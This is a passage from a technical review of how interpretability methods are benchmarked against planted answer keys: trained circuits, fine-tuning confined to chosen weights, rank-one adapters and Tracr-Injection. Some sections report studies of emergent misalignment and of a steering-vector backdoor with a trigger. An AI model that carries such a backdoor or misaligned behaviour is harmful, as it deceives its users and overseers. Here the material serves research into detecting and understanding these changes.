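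Their second comparison used ACDC, a circuit search method described below. For each network, they ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at a range of cutoffs and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, these accuracies had an average correlation of 0.80 between SIIT and ordinary networks, and 0.57 between compiled and ordinary ones. Networks trained with the older method again correlated slightly more strongly with ordinary ones, at 0.86. For most tasks, the circuits were also harder for ACDC to recover in SIIT networks than in compiled ones.

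This is decent evidence that SIIT networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but weaker evidence that they are realistic. A histogram shows how large the weights are but not how they are arranged, and the one reported comparison covers a single matrix for a single task. The strictness loss also trains nodes outside the circuit to have no effect on the output, which ordinary training does not do. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the nodes of the published name-completion circuit in GPT-2, the average effect was 0.028, compared with 0.009 for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes mattered more than some inside. In their own name-completion model, the median circuit node had an effect of 0.99. A search method that works on InterpBench has therefore been tested on a much clearer signal than it would find in GPT-2.

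### How the search methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on the 16 main models:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a cutoff.
- Node subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the nodes. It rewards masks that preserve the output and penalises masks that keep many nodes.
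- Edge subnetwork probing does the same with a mask over edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching applied to edges.
- EAP-IG is EAP with integrated gradients.

They scored each ranking by AUROC over edges and compared ACDC with the other methods.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
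| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a random model exceeds the other method's score on a random model, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference. ACDC clearly beat node probing, although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on hand-found circuits. Part of ACDC's advantage may come from the scoring. Node probing returns nodes, and Gupta and colleagues counted every edge between two returned nodes as part of its answer, so even a perfect list of nodes could produce false edges. The much smaller effect for edge probing fits this explanation.

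An effect of 0.541 is close to no effect, so a p-value of 0.028 looks odd. The paper names a test for unpaired samples, but with 16 models and an effect of 0.742, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02, not the published 0.0004. The published values fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model and suits this experiment better. ACDC probably beat edge probing by a small margin on many of the models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but their test only failed to find a difference, and 16 models are too few to rule one out.

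Plain EAP did worst. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap test came out perfect, and they suggest that this hurt EAP and subnetwork probing. Small gradients alone can't fully explain EAP's result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the edges, and shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave that order unchanged. The gradients must have shrunk unevenly, as they do when some components are saturated.

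EAP also did much better when Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on their own 16 models.

| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision at the true size | Median recall at the true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 50% | 36% |

Here EAP ranks well above both kinds of probing. The two studies used different sets of models, and Tan and colleagues used other labelled models to choose how to turn each method's scores into a circuit, including whether to ignore the sign of a score. Either difference could explain the change in ranking, and neither study tests them separately. The ranking also depends on how the ROC curve is drawn. ACDC has the highest median when the curve uses every available cutoff, but EAP-IG has the highest when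 the curve uses ten fixed circuit sizes.

In the last two columns, each method can select at most as many edges as the true circuit has. Under this limit, even ACDC, which has a nearly perfect AUROC, finds little more than half of the true edges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness on 16 InterpBench models, where missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's. An edge found only in the fine-tuned model may therefore have existed before fine-tuning, when the method missed it.

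The collection is also less varied than its total of 86 models suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 models whose circuits were identical to those of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the programs apply a single function to each number, such as squaring it or taking its sine, which needs only an MLP. Anders reviewed the models available in 2024 and judged that some did not work as intended and others had memorised their task. He considered five models the most robust, and all five are among the 16 that Gupta and colleagues used to compare the search methods. The comparison would be more convincing if its results held on those five alone.

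### Several circuits through one MLP

Each InterpBench model performs one task, so a component is either part of the circuit or unused. In a language model, a component that fine-tuning changes usually has other functions too. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are one reason it is hard to tell what a change to a neuron does.

Anders tried to build models with known circuits and polysemantic neurons. He wrote high-level models for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing repeats of the previous token, and removing tokens that have appeared earlier. After confirming that SIIT could train each task on its own, he combined several into one network. An extra token at the start of the input identifies the task, and he assigned one attention head to read it. The circuits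 use separate heads but share an MLP.

Combining the tasks caused a problem for the swaps. If the base is a bracket task and the source is a letter task, swapping in the source's task token means the network should treat brackets as letters. Anders replaced tokens that don't exist in the new task with random ones that do. This keeps the swap well defined but makes some training examples arbitrary.

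Anders also simplified the training. The original algorithm updates the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, and a single update on the summed loss had worked worse. Anders suspected that the cause was the optimiser, which keeps a running average of past gradients. When he gave older gradients less weight in that average, a single update worked. The later InterpBench models also use a summed loss.

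Anders released the combined models but ran out of time to test whether any of their neurons are polysemantic. The training doesn't require them to be. If an MLP has enough neurons, each task could use a separate group, and the circuits would then share the MLP but no neurons. The models do have known circuits that pass through the same component, but until someone checks for polysemantic neurons, they can't be used to test whether a method can separate a planted change from the other functions of the same neurons.

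### Retraining one known circuit into another

None of these models comes with a "before" version. SIIT could supply one if experimenters trained a network to contain one circuit and then continued training it with a different high-level model. A literature search in December 2026 found no published example of this, so what follows is a proposed design with predicted results.

The program that computes the share of tokens so far that are "x" is a convenient starting point. In the base model, the first MLP marks each "x", a head averages the marks into a fraction $f$, and the last MLP has no assigned job. The new task is to output the share of tokens that are *not* "x", which is $1-f$. At least two circuits can do this, and each differs from the original by one node:

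- In the late version, the last MLP gets a job. It reads $f$ and writes $c = 1-2f$. The residual stream adds this to the $f$ that is already there, so the output is $f + c = 1-f$. For the third token of "x a c x", $f$ is 1/3, $c$ is also 1/3, and the output is 2/3.
- In the early version, the first MLP marks every token that is not "x". The head averages these marks as before, and the last MLP stays idle.

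The experimenters would train two copies of the same base model, one towards each circuit. Both copies would behave identically, but the planted change would be at opposite ends of the network. A method that gives the same location for both must be wrong about at least one, and no method could tell the copies apart by their behaviour.

If training leaves the other components as they were, copying single activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model should restore the following shares of the change:

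| Activation copied into the base model | Late version | Early version |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0% | 100% |
| Attention head | 0% | 100% |
| Last MLP | 100% | 0% |

Activation patching should therefore locate the late change exactly. For the early change, it should give the first MLP and the head equal scores, and only a weight swap should distinguish them.

The predictions depend on that "if", because the three losses constrain what each component does but don't fix its weights. In the late version, the head might start to write $2f$ and the last MLP $1-3f$, which would leave the output at $1-f$. The alignment loss would rule this out only if $f$ and $c$ are separate parts of the output in the high-level model, so that swapping $c$ alone must give exactly the intended sum. Even then, many weights could drift without changing the result of any swap. The experimenters could remove this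 uncertainty by freezing everything except the last MLP in one copy and the first MLP in the other. They would then know both the circuit and where the change was made.

The design also needs a null control, a third copy that trains for as long on the original task with all its weights free. Any difference a method detects in this copy is drift. Before comparing methods, the experimenters should repeat the swap tests on every copy, including swaps of several unassigned components at once. The existing InterpBench model for this program would make a poor base because it is the one whose accuracy fell to 0% when averages replaced everything outside its circuit.

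Two published projects come close to parts of this design. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 networks for each algorithm, all with at least 96% accuracy. They then measured whether two networks share an algorithm by comparing their activations. This measure averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between those and the two that count. Models with matching behaviour and different known circuits can therefore be made in large numbers. But Sun and Toneva did not make any of these networks by retraining one that used another algorithm.

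*Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains an existing model, GPT-2, to concentrate its name-completion circuit, much as Anders had proposed. Swapping the outputs of the heads that copy the name produced the predicted answer 99.5% of the time both before and after this training, so this check cannot show that the training changed anything. A swap one step earlier in the circuit distinguished the two models better. Researchers have also only proposed a circuit for the original GPT-2, so we don't know for certain what circuit the training started from.

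Many attempts to build such pairs are likely to fail. When Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 further TracrBench programs, 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour and one program did not compile in time, leaving eight usable networks. A retrained pair needs two successful training runs in a row, although the second should be easier if only one node has to change.

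## Confining fine-tuning to chosen weights

Freezing most of a network is a simpler way to plant a change than training the network to contain a circuit, and it works on ordinary pretrained language models. The experimenters choose some weights, let fine-tuning adjust only those, and then test whether a method can find them. If $m$ is a mask with a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every other weight, the fine-tuned model is

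$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever change training makes and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The answer key is definitive for the frozen weights, which fine-tuning cannot change, but less so for the others. A weight that was free to change may have changed a lot, barely changed, or changed without affecting the new behaviour.

### One sentence in a few hundred neurons

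Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used this construction for their INJ benchmark. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All four language models they tested were trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could predict the sentence almost perfectly from its first token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, so 0.1% is 307 output vectors, or about half a million weights.

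They then gave the finished model and the sentence to five methods:

- Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients works as described earlier, using 20 points between zero and each neuron's actual activation.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, and averages this over the sentence.
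- Slimming learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every neuron at the same time. It minimises $\ell(m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$, where $m_i$ is now the multiplier for neuron $i$, $\ell$ is the model's loss on the sentence and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise keeping neurons.
- Hard Concrete works like Slimming but pushes the multipliers towards exactly 0 or 1.

Each method returned the same share of neurons from every layer. The table gives recall when the list is about as long as the answer key. In each cell, the first figure is for 1% of neurons and the second for 0.1%.

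| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% / 56.4% | 29.7% / 47.5% | 34.3% / 48.5% | 36.8% / 46.4% |
| Slimming | 48.1% / 58.9% | 19.3% / 35.4% | 37.0% / 48.3% | 39.9% / 48.5% |
| Zero-Out | 24.9% / 54.1% | 4.1% / 14.3% | 10.6% / 16.5% | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% / 53.5% | 4.3% / 13.8% | 11.6% / 18.0% | 12.8% / 29.3% |
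| Activations | 3.0% / 11.1% | 2.1% / 7.5% | 7.8% / 21.6% | 7.9% / 34.0% |
| Random choice | 1.0% / 0.1% | 1.0% / 0.1% | 1.0% / 0.1% | 1.0% / 0.1% |

Every method beat chance, but precision is about the same as recall for lists of this length, so four in ten of the neurons in even the best list were wrong. Longer lists included more of the key. When the key was 0.1% of neurons and the list 0.5%, Slimming found 94.4% of the key in the smallest model and 71.0% in the largest. But at least four fifths of any list that long must be wrong, because it is five times as long as the key. The fixed quota per layer also helped the methods, because the randomly drawn key had roughly equal numbers of neurons in every layer. Recall was lower when the methods could choose freely across layers.

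Zero-Out's results are the most instructive because it measures each neuron's effect exactly. In the smallest model with 0.1% of neurons trainable, the key has only about 37 neurons, and Zero-Out did nearly as well as the two methods that learn multipliers. In GPT-2 XL with 1% trainable, the key has about 3,000 neurons, and Zero-Out found 4.1% of them while Hard Concrete found 29.7%. This is probably because the other neurons can still reproduce a sentence when one of thousands is removed, which is the same problem that duplicate components cause. Integrated gradients scored about the same as Zero-Out on the three models where both ran, so approximation error can't explain its low recall. Chang and colleagues also attribute the advantage of Slimming and Hard Concrete to masking many neurons together.

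Those two methods are also fairly fast. Slimming took 12 seconds on one graphics card to score every neuron in Pythia-6.9B for one memorised passage, and Hard Concrete took about a minute. Integrated gradients took 43 minutes and Zero-Out took 8.5 hours.

### A benchmark for one model, not for two

None of the five methods uses the base model. Anyone who had it could subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones and see every changed output vector. INJ therefore tests whether a method can find a memory inside a single model, and its scores are little evidence of how well methods that compare two models work.

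Activation patching between the two models can miss the edited neurons here, because training changes a neuron's output vector $v_i$ but not the weights that compute its activation $h_i$. If $h_i$ is 0.5 in the base model and nothing earlier in the network has changed, it is also 0.5 in the fine-tuned model. Copying it across then has no effect, so the edited neuron scores zero. A later frozen neuron whose input depends on the edited neuron's output can still get a high score, like component B in the earlier toy network. Copying the whole contribution $h_i v_i$, or swapping the output vector itself, would avoid this problem.

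### Deleting text the model memorised by itself

Nobody confined the memories that a model forms in pretraining to chosen weights, so a ranking of methods on planted sentences may not apply to them. Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark, DEL, to check. They collected 505 passages that each of the two Pythia models could reproduce almost word for word, and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, famous quotations and web addresses. For each passage, they use a method to pick neurons, set those neurons to zero, and count how many tokens the model now gets wrong. They also count errors on the other memorised passages, which a precise method should leave intact.

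The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first. The first figure is for the target passage and the second for the other passages.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
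| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

In Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected erased 57.7% of the target tokens, but also 14.7% of the model's other memorised text. Removing those selected by integrated gradients erased less of both.

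Some of that damage may reflect how the model stores text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also hurt other addresses, with similar effects among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete fails to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. DEL can't tell which, because the correct neurons aren't known in advance.

Both benchmarks rank Hard Concrete and Slimming above the other three methods. The finer order varies, although Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. On both Pythia models, for instance, Activations found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did when 0.1% were trainable. The agreement on the top two methods is still useful evidence, because one benchmark has a planted answer and the other has natural memories. It would be stronger if DEL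 used a different kind of removal, because Slimming and Hard Concrete learn which neurons to keep by turning the rest down towards zero, and DEL then scores these methods by setting neurons to zero.

Both benchmarks also consider only MLP neurons. Chang and colleagues chose these because earlier work had treated MLPs as the place where models store knowledge. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes word-for-word memorisation as spread over many triggers and entangled with general language ability. It also cites a study that reduced this memorisation by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. INJ cannot measure how well a method would find a memory that attention helps to store.

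### Wrong labels in two of twelve layers

Dankers and Titov used a harder design and larger units, namely whole layers. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on a range of text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they changed 15% of the training labels at random, so a model could fit those examples only by memorising them. In the control experiment, memorising them could change only layers 1 and 2, layers 6 and 7, or layers 11 and 12.

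The model learned a second task at the same time, and that task could change every layer, so the other ten layers did not stay frozen. Subtracting the base model's weights would therefore show changes in every layer. This setup is closer to real fine-tuning, where the change of interest is mixed with others.

Dankers and Titov tested four methods on nine tasks:

- Layer swapping replaces layers with those of a twin model that learned the correct labels, and counts how many wrong labels the model forgets.
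- Layer retraining resets layers to their pretrained weights, trains only those layers on the correctly labelled examples, and makes the same count.
- The gradient method measures how strongly each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- Probing trains a classifier to tell mislabelled examples from the others using a layer's activations, and credits each layer with the improvement over the layer before it.

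Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of the two correct layers first. Gradients and probing did so just over 60% of the time, while a random guess would do so one time in six. On Pythia, the gradient method barely beat guessing, even though the researchers had used two other tasks to choose how to process the gradients.

Dankers and Titov warn that the near-perfect scores don't guarantee the same accuracy on an unconfined model, because freezing by layer suits methods that work by layer. If only layers 6 and 7 could learn the wrong labels, the twin's layer 3 differs little from the original in ways that matter for those labels, so swapping it should do almost nothing. The experimenters have in effect arranged for one swap to work and the others to fail. A harder test of layer swapping would confine the change to a few neurons in each of several layers. The design doesn't favor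 gradients and probing in this way, so their 60% is probably a fairer indication of what they can do, but also a reason not to rely on either alone.

Results were very different when training on the wrong labels could change the whole network. Replacing any single layer usually made the model forget less than 15% as many wrong labels as replacing all twelve did. In the two cases Dankers and Titov examined most closely, both using OPT-125m, completely undoing the memorisation required changing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, although this depended on the task. In a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered most.

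An early layer can score highly without storing more than later layers. Dankers and Titov tracked the representations of mislabelled examples and found that they moved gradually, over many layers, from their original class towards the assigned one. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this drift on every task, while replacing the top six stopped it on only a few. An early replacement takes effect before the representation has moved far, but a late one may have to reverse a shift that is already complete.

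The control experiment shows that two layers are enough to memorise the wrong labels, whether the pair is near the bottom, middle or top of the network. Localised storage was therefore possible in these networks, but ordinary training spread the memorisation over most layers in the same kinds of model.

### Adapters with a single direction

Low-rank adapters can confine a change much more tightly. An adapter of rank one replaces a weight matrix's output $Wx$ with

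$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add some multiple of $b$. The experimenters know which matrix changed and also the one direction in which its output could change.

The best-known examples concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using one rank-one adapter on the output matrix of a single MLP in the middle of the network. The adapter had fewer than 20,000 trained parameters, compared with the model's 14 billion. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites this as part of the evidence that the effect is robust, but notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so widely.

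Soligo and colleagues then compared a misaligned model with the model it came from to look for a direction in the activations that carries the misalignment. Nadaf (2026) summarises their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Removing the direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

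This direction is clearly causal, but its cosine similarity to the rank-one adapter's update was only 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It would therefore be almost completely wrong to treat the causal direction as what training wrote into the model. The causal direction and the update are still connected. Removing the causal direction from the update lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%, and their effects on later activations grew more alike, reaching a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, even 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations above what random directions would give. The simplest reading is that frozen layers after the adapter turn much of what it writes into the direction that controls the behaviour.

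Nadaf's own experiments support the same conclusion. He extracted a small set of directions from the original Qwen model by comparing its activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6% compared with 26.7%), so training could produce the behaviour without changing the weights along these directions. The first result needs some caution because that model also failed to learn the narrow task, and Nadaf did not test its general abilities.

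Knowing the trained vectors does not make their movement during training easy to interpret. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's vectors turned sharply at about the time the misalignment appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the single-adapter experiment with risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment and saw one sharp turn, at around step 200, but it didn't match the change in behaviour. Later rounds of training produced many such turns whether the model was getting better or worse. (The behaviour scores that they cite for this comparison appear to come from a run with a larger adapter, so a matched comparison would be more convincing.)

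Other studies have tried to recover a mechanism from confined adapters. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on examples that imply something they never state. In one task, the training examples showed the model always choosing the risky option, and the test was whether it would then describe itself as a risk-taker. An adapter on a single MLP did as well as adapters on every layer, provided the MLP was between layers 20 and 30. The adapter had rank 64, so it could have added vectors in many directions, but the vectors it added at different tokens nearly always lay along a single line. It therefore acted mostly as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations whatever the input.

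The researchers could extract this vector and use it without the adapter, but on a task about numerical functions it worked less reliably and generalised worse. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* reports a similar result on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. An adapter on one layer was enough to cause misalignment, but the steering vectors taken from it reproduced only part of the effect.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) restricts the form of the change but not its location. It puts rank-one adapters on 448 weight matrices throughout Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and these adapters recover most of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. Each adapter adds a fixed vector scaled by one number, so 448 numbers per token describe everything the adapters add. These numbers were about as easy to interpret as the activations of ordinary MLP neurons, but nobody planted meanings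 for them, so the interpretations cannot be checked against a known answer.

### Trainable weights that do nothing

Chang and colleagues assume that every trainable output vector helps the model recall the planted sentence, and they acknowledge that this may be false. The gradient for an output vector shows why. If $L$ is the loss and $o_t$ is the MLP's output at token $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t}.$$

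A neuron whose activation stays near zero throughout the sentence gets almost no gradient. Even if the optimiser moves its output vector, the neuron adds almost nothing to the result. A random draw will include some neurons like this, and INJ counts a method as wrong for leaving them out.

If 300 neurons were trainable but only 200 mattered, a method that ranked those 200 first and filled the rest of its list with frozen neurons would score 67%, despite correctly identifying which trained neurons matter. Chang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by making fewer neurons trainable, so that the model would need all of them. Recall rose when they reduced the trainable share from 1% to 0.1% of neurons, even though the recall expected by chance fell tenfold. This fits their explanation, but a smaller set of trainable neurons also has less redundancy, which would help Zero-Out and integrated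 gradients in particular.

A better answer key would give each trainable vector a score instead of a yes or no. To find the scores, the experimenters could restore vectors to their original values, one at a time and in random groups, and measure how much of the sentence the model loses. The random groups would help catch vectors that duplicate each other's effect.

### Frozen weights that do the work

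The model also needs more than the trained vectors to recite a sentence. Frozen weights determine when each trained neuron is active, and frozen layers turn its output into a prediction. Some of the neurons that INJ counts as false positives may therefore play a causal role in the recitation.

Wang and colleagues found an example of this division of labour. They trained a steering vector to give Gemma a backdoor, so that it would choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting behaviour depended on the trigger almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. Since the vector is the same for every prompt, something in the frozen model must detect the trigger. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the last token's original attention queries, which help determine which tokens the attention heads attend to. They call this evidence preliminary,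 but it suggests that the vector makes existing heads attend to the trigger. Almost all of the backdoor's logic is therefore outside the vector, even though the vector is the only edit.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that training only steering vectors added to a model matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems in most of its comparisons. The paper's working assumption is that a steering vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones, so it takes this result as evidence that the base models already had the ability. Where the vectors fell short, low-rank adapters usually closed the gap.

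### Whether a confined change resembles a free one

Confinement may also change what the model learns. In two of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to identify a numerical function or a city from indirect examples. With adapters on every layer, the model almost completely failed to name or describe the function or city when tested. It passed the test for the function $3x+2$ and did moderately well on the cities when it had an adapter on only one well-chosen layer, probably because a single adapter had less capacity to overfit. The researchers also trained steering vectors for the same function with different random seeds. These vectors had low similarity to one another, so the location and the data together did not determine the solution.

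Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the kind of fine-tuning could reverse the direction in which the same data moved a model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, once with a low-rank adapter and once by updating all the weights. With the adapter, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They also compared the average shift in activations with a direction associated with misaligned answers. The cosine was +0.17 for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

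That result depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause widespread misalignment. The two methods also used different learning rates, and some of the experiments used only one random seed. But the result is a good reason not to treat a rank-one adapter as a small-scale version of full fine-tuning. A method could recover the adapter's direction perfectly and still predict the wrong sign for the effect of full fine-tuning on the same data.

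## Teaching a known algorithm to a pretrained language model

Experimenters who freeze weights know where a change must lie, but not what the changed weights compute. In *Tracr-Injection*, Tomás Vergara-Browne and Álvaro Soto instead fine-tuned GPT-2-large without confining the change to chosen weights, but specified the intermediate results the model should hold on its way to an answer. They took those results from three programs that they wrote in RASP and compiled with Tracr. One counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, one adds two whole numbers, and one checks whether brackets balance.

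The bracket program handles three kinds of brackets and ignores how they nest, so "[(])" counts as balanced. For each kind, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It outputs "yes" if every difference ends at zero and none is ever negative.

| After reading | [ | ( | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brackets still open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round brackets still open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
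| Anything unbalanced? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Training pushes GPT-2-large to carry these variables in the same order as the compiled model does.

### Matching the compiled model's activations

The compiled model and GPT-2-large both process each training example. A learned linear map $W$ shrinks GPT-2's residual stream to the width of the compiled model's. Let $h^i$ be GPT-2's activation after layer $i$, $c^i$ the compiled model's activation after its own layer $i$, and $k$ the number of layers in the compiled model. The loss is

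$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{algorithm}} + L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{algorithm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big[1 - \cos\big(W h^i,\, c^i\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer. The second falls to zero when GPT-2's mapped activations point in the same directions as the compiled ones at every layer. The third is a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to what they were before training. All three have equal weight.

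The algorithm term penalizes mistakes only lightly. The bracket program has about 30 variables, and the compiled model marks the current value of each with a 1 in its own slot. If GPT-2 gets one variable wrong and the other 29 right, the cosine is still 29/30, only about 0.03 below its maximum. Many variables also keep the same value at every token, which makes them easy to match.

With these three terms alone, GPT-2 could carry the program's variables without using them. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore added a shuffle after layer $k$. It splits each activation into a part inside the planted subspace, which $W$ reads, and a part outside it. Each example keeps its inside part but receives the outside part of another example in the batch. For example, if activations have two coordinates and $W$ reads only the first, (3, 5) and (1, 2) become (3, 2) and (1, 5). Any information about the answer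 outside the subspace now comes from the wrong example, so the later layers learn to rely on the inside part.

The shuffle happens only after layer $k$, so it doesn't force the earlier layers to compute the answer from the bracket differences. By then, the planted subspace already contains the program's final answer, and the later layers need to read only that variable. The earlier layers could hold the correct differences but compute the answer another way and write it into the subspace. Strict interchange training constrains the computation more because it also tests the intermediate values. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest distilling the program's causal structure as future work.

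### Accuracy and the noise test

For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-2-large on the same tasks, with the same text term but without the algorithm term or the shuffle.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Adding | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Both kinds of training left the model's general language ability almost intact. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.5% on a Shakespeare corpus, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage changed by at most 0.1 points. Before training, GPT-2 scored 0% on brackets, even though guessing yes or no should be right half the time. It was presumably not answering in the required form, so part of what each kind of training changed was just the form of its answers. Comparing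 a trained model with the base model would pick up that change too.

Vergara-Browne and Soto then tested whether the bracket model uses the planted subspace. They added noise after layer $k$, either in the directions that encode the answer or in an equal number of random directions. Noise in the answer directions did more damage at every size they tried. They describe this as partial evidence that the model uses these directions.

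Random directions are an easy control to beat here. Throughout training, the shuffle replaced everything outside the subspace at that same layer, so the model had already learned to tolerate disturbances there. The test also covers only the program's last variable. It doesn't check whether the model uses the differences that are supposed to produce that variable.

### Strings unlike the training data

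A model that has learned the program should handle any input the program handles. Vergara-Browne and Soto tried three unusual kinds of input for each task. The compiled programs could solve only some of these, because Tracr fixes the maximum length and the set of tokens in advance.

| Test | Can the compiled program do it? | Tracr-Injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: balanced string without its last bracket | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
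| Brackets: up to three times the training length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: a fourth kind, "<>" | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting: strings of x's only | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: every "y" replaced by "z" | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting: up to three times the training length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adding: a carry through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Adding: four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
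| Adding: decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bracket results are the best evidence that the method changed how the model works, since the injected model beat the ordinary one on all three tests. They are weaker evidence that the model copied the program. The compiled program can't solve two of the tests because it has no variable for "<>", so the model's success there must come from something more general than the program or different from it. In the third test, every correct answer is "no" and every string has an odd number of brackets, so a model could pass by answering "no" whenever the number of brackets is odd, since such a string can't balance. All three tests use yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores far better than it does on counting questions.

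Counting accuracy fell to 2.8% at triple length, but this alone doesn't show that the planting failed, because the compiled program couldn't have counted those strings either. The test with "z" is stronger evidence that it failed. The program looks for x's and ignores everything else, so replacing every "y" with "z" should make no difference, but the model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. The model therefore depends on the y's in a way that the program does not. The sums with carries are similar evidence, since the program solves them perfectly and 299 and 1 are both within the range of numbers used in training.

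Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model seems to stop representing the program's variables on inputs far from its training data, but they infer this from its answers. Decoding the variables on the failed strings would be more informative, because a correct count followed by a wrong answer would suggest a fault in the later layers, while a wrong count would suggest one in the earlier layers.

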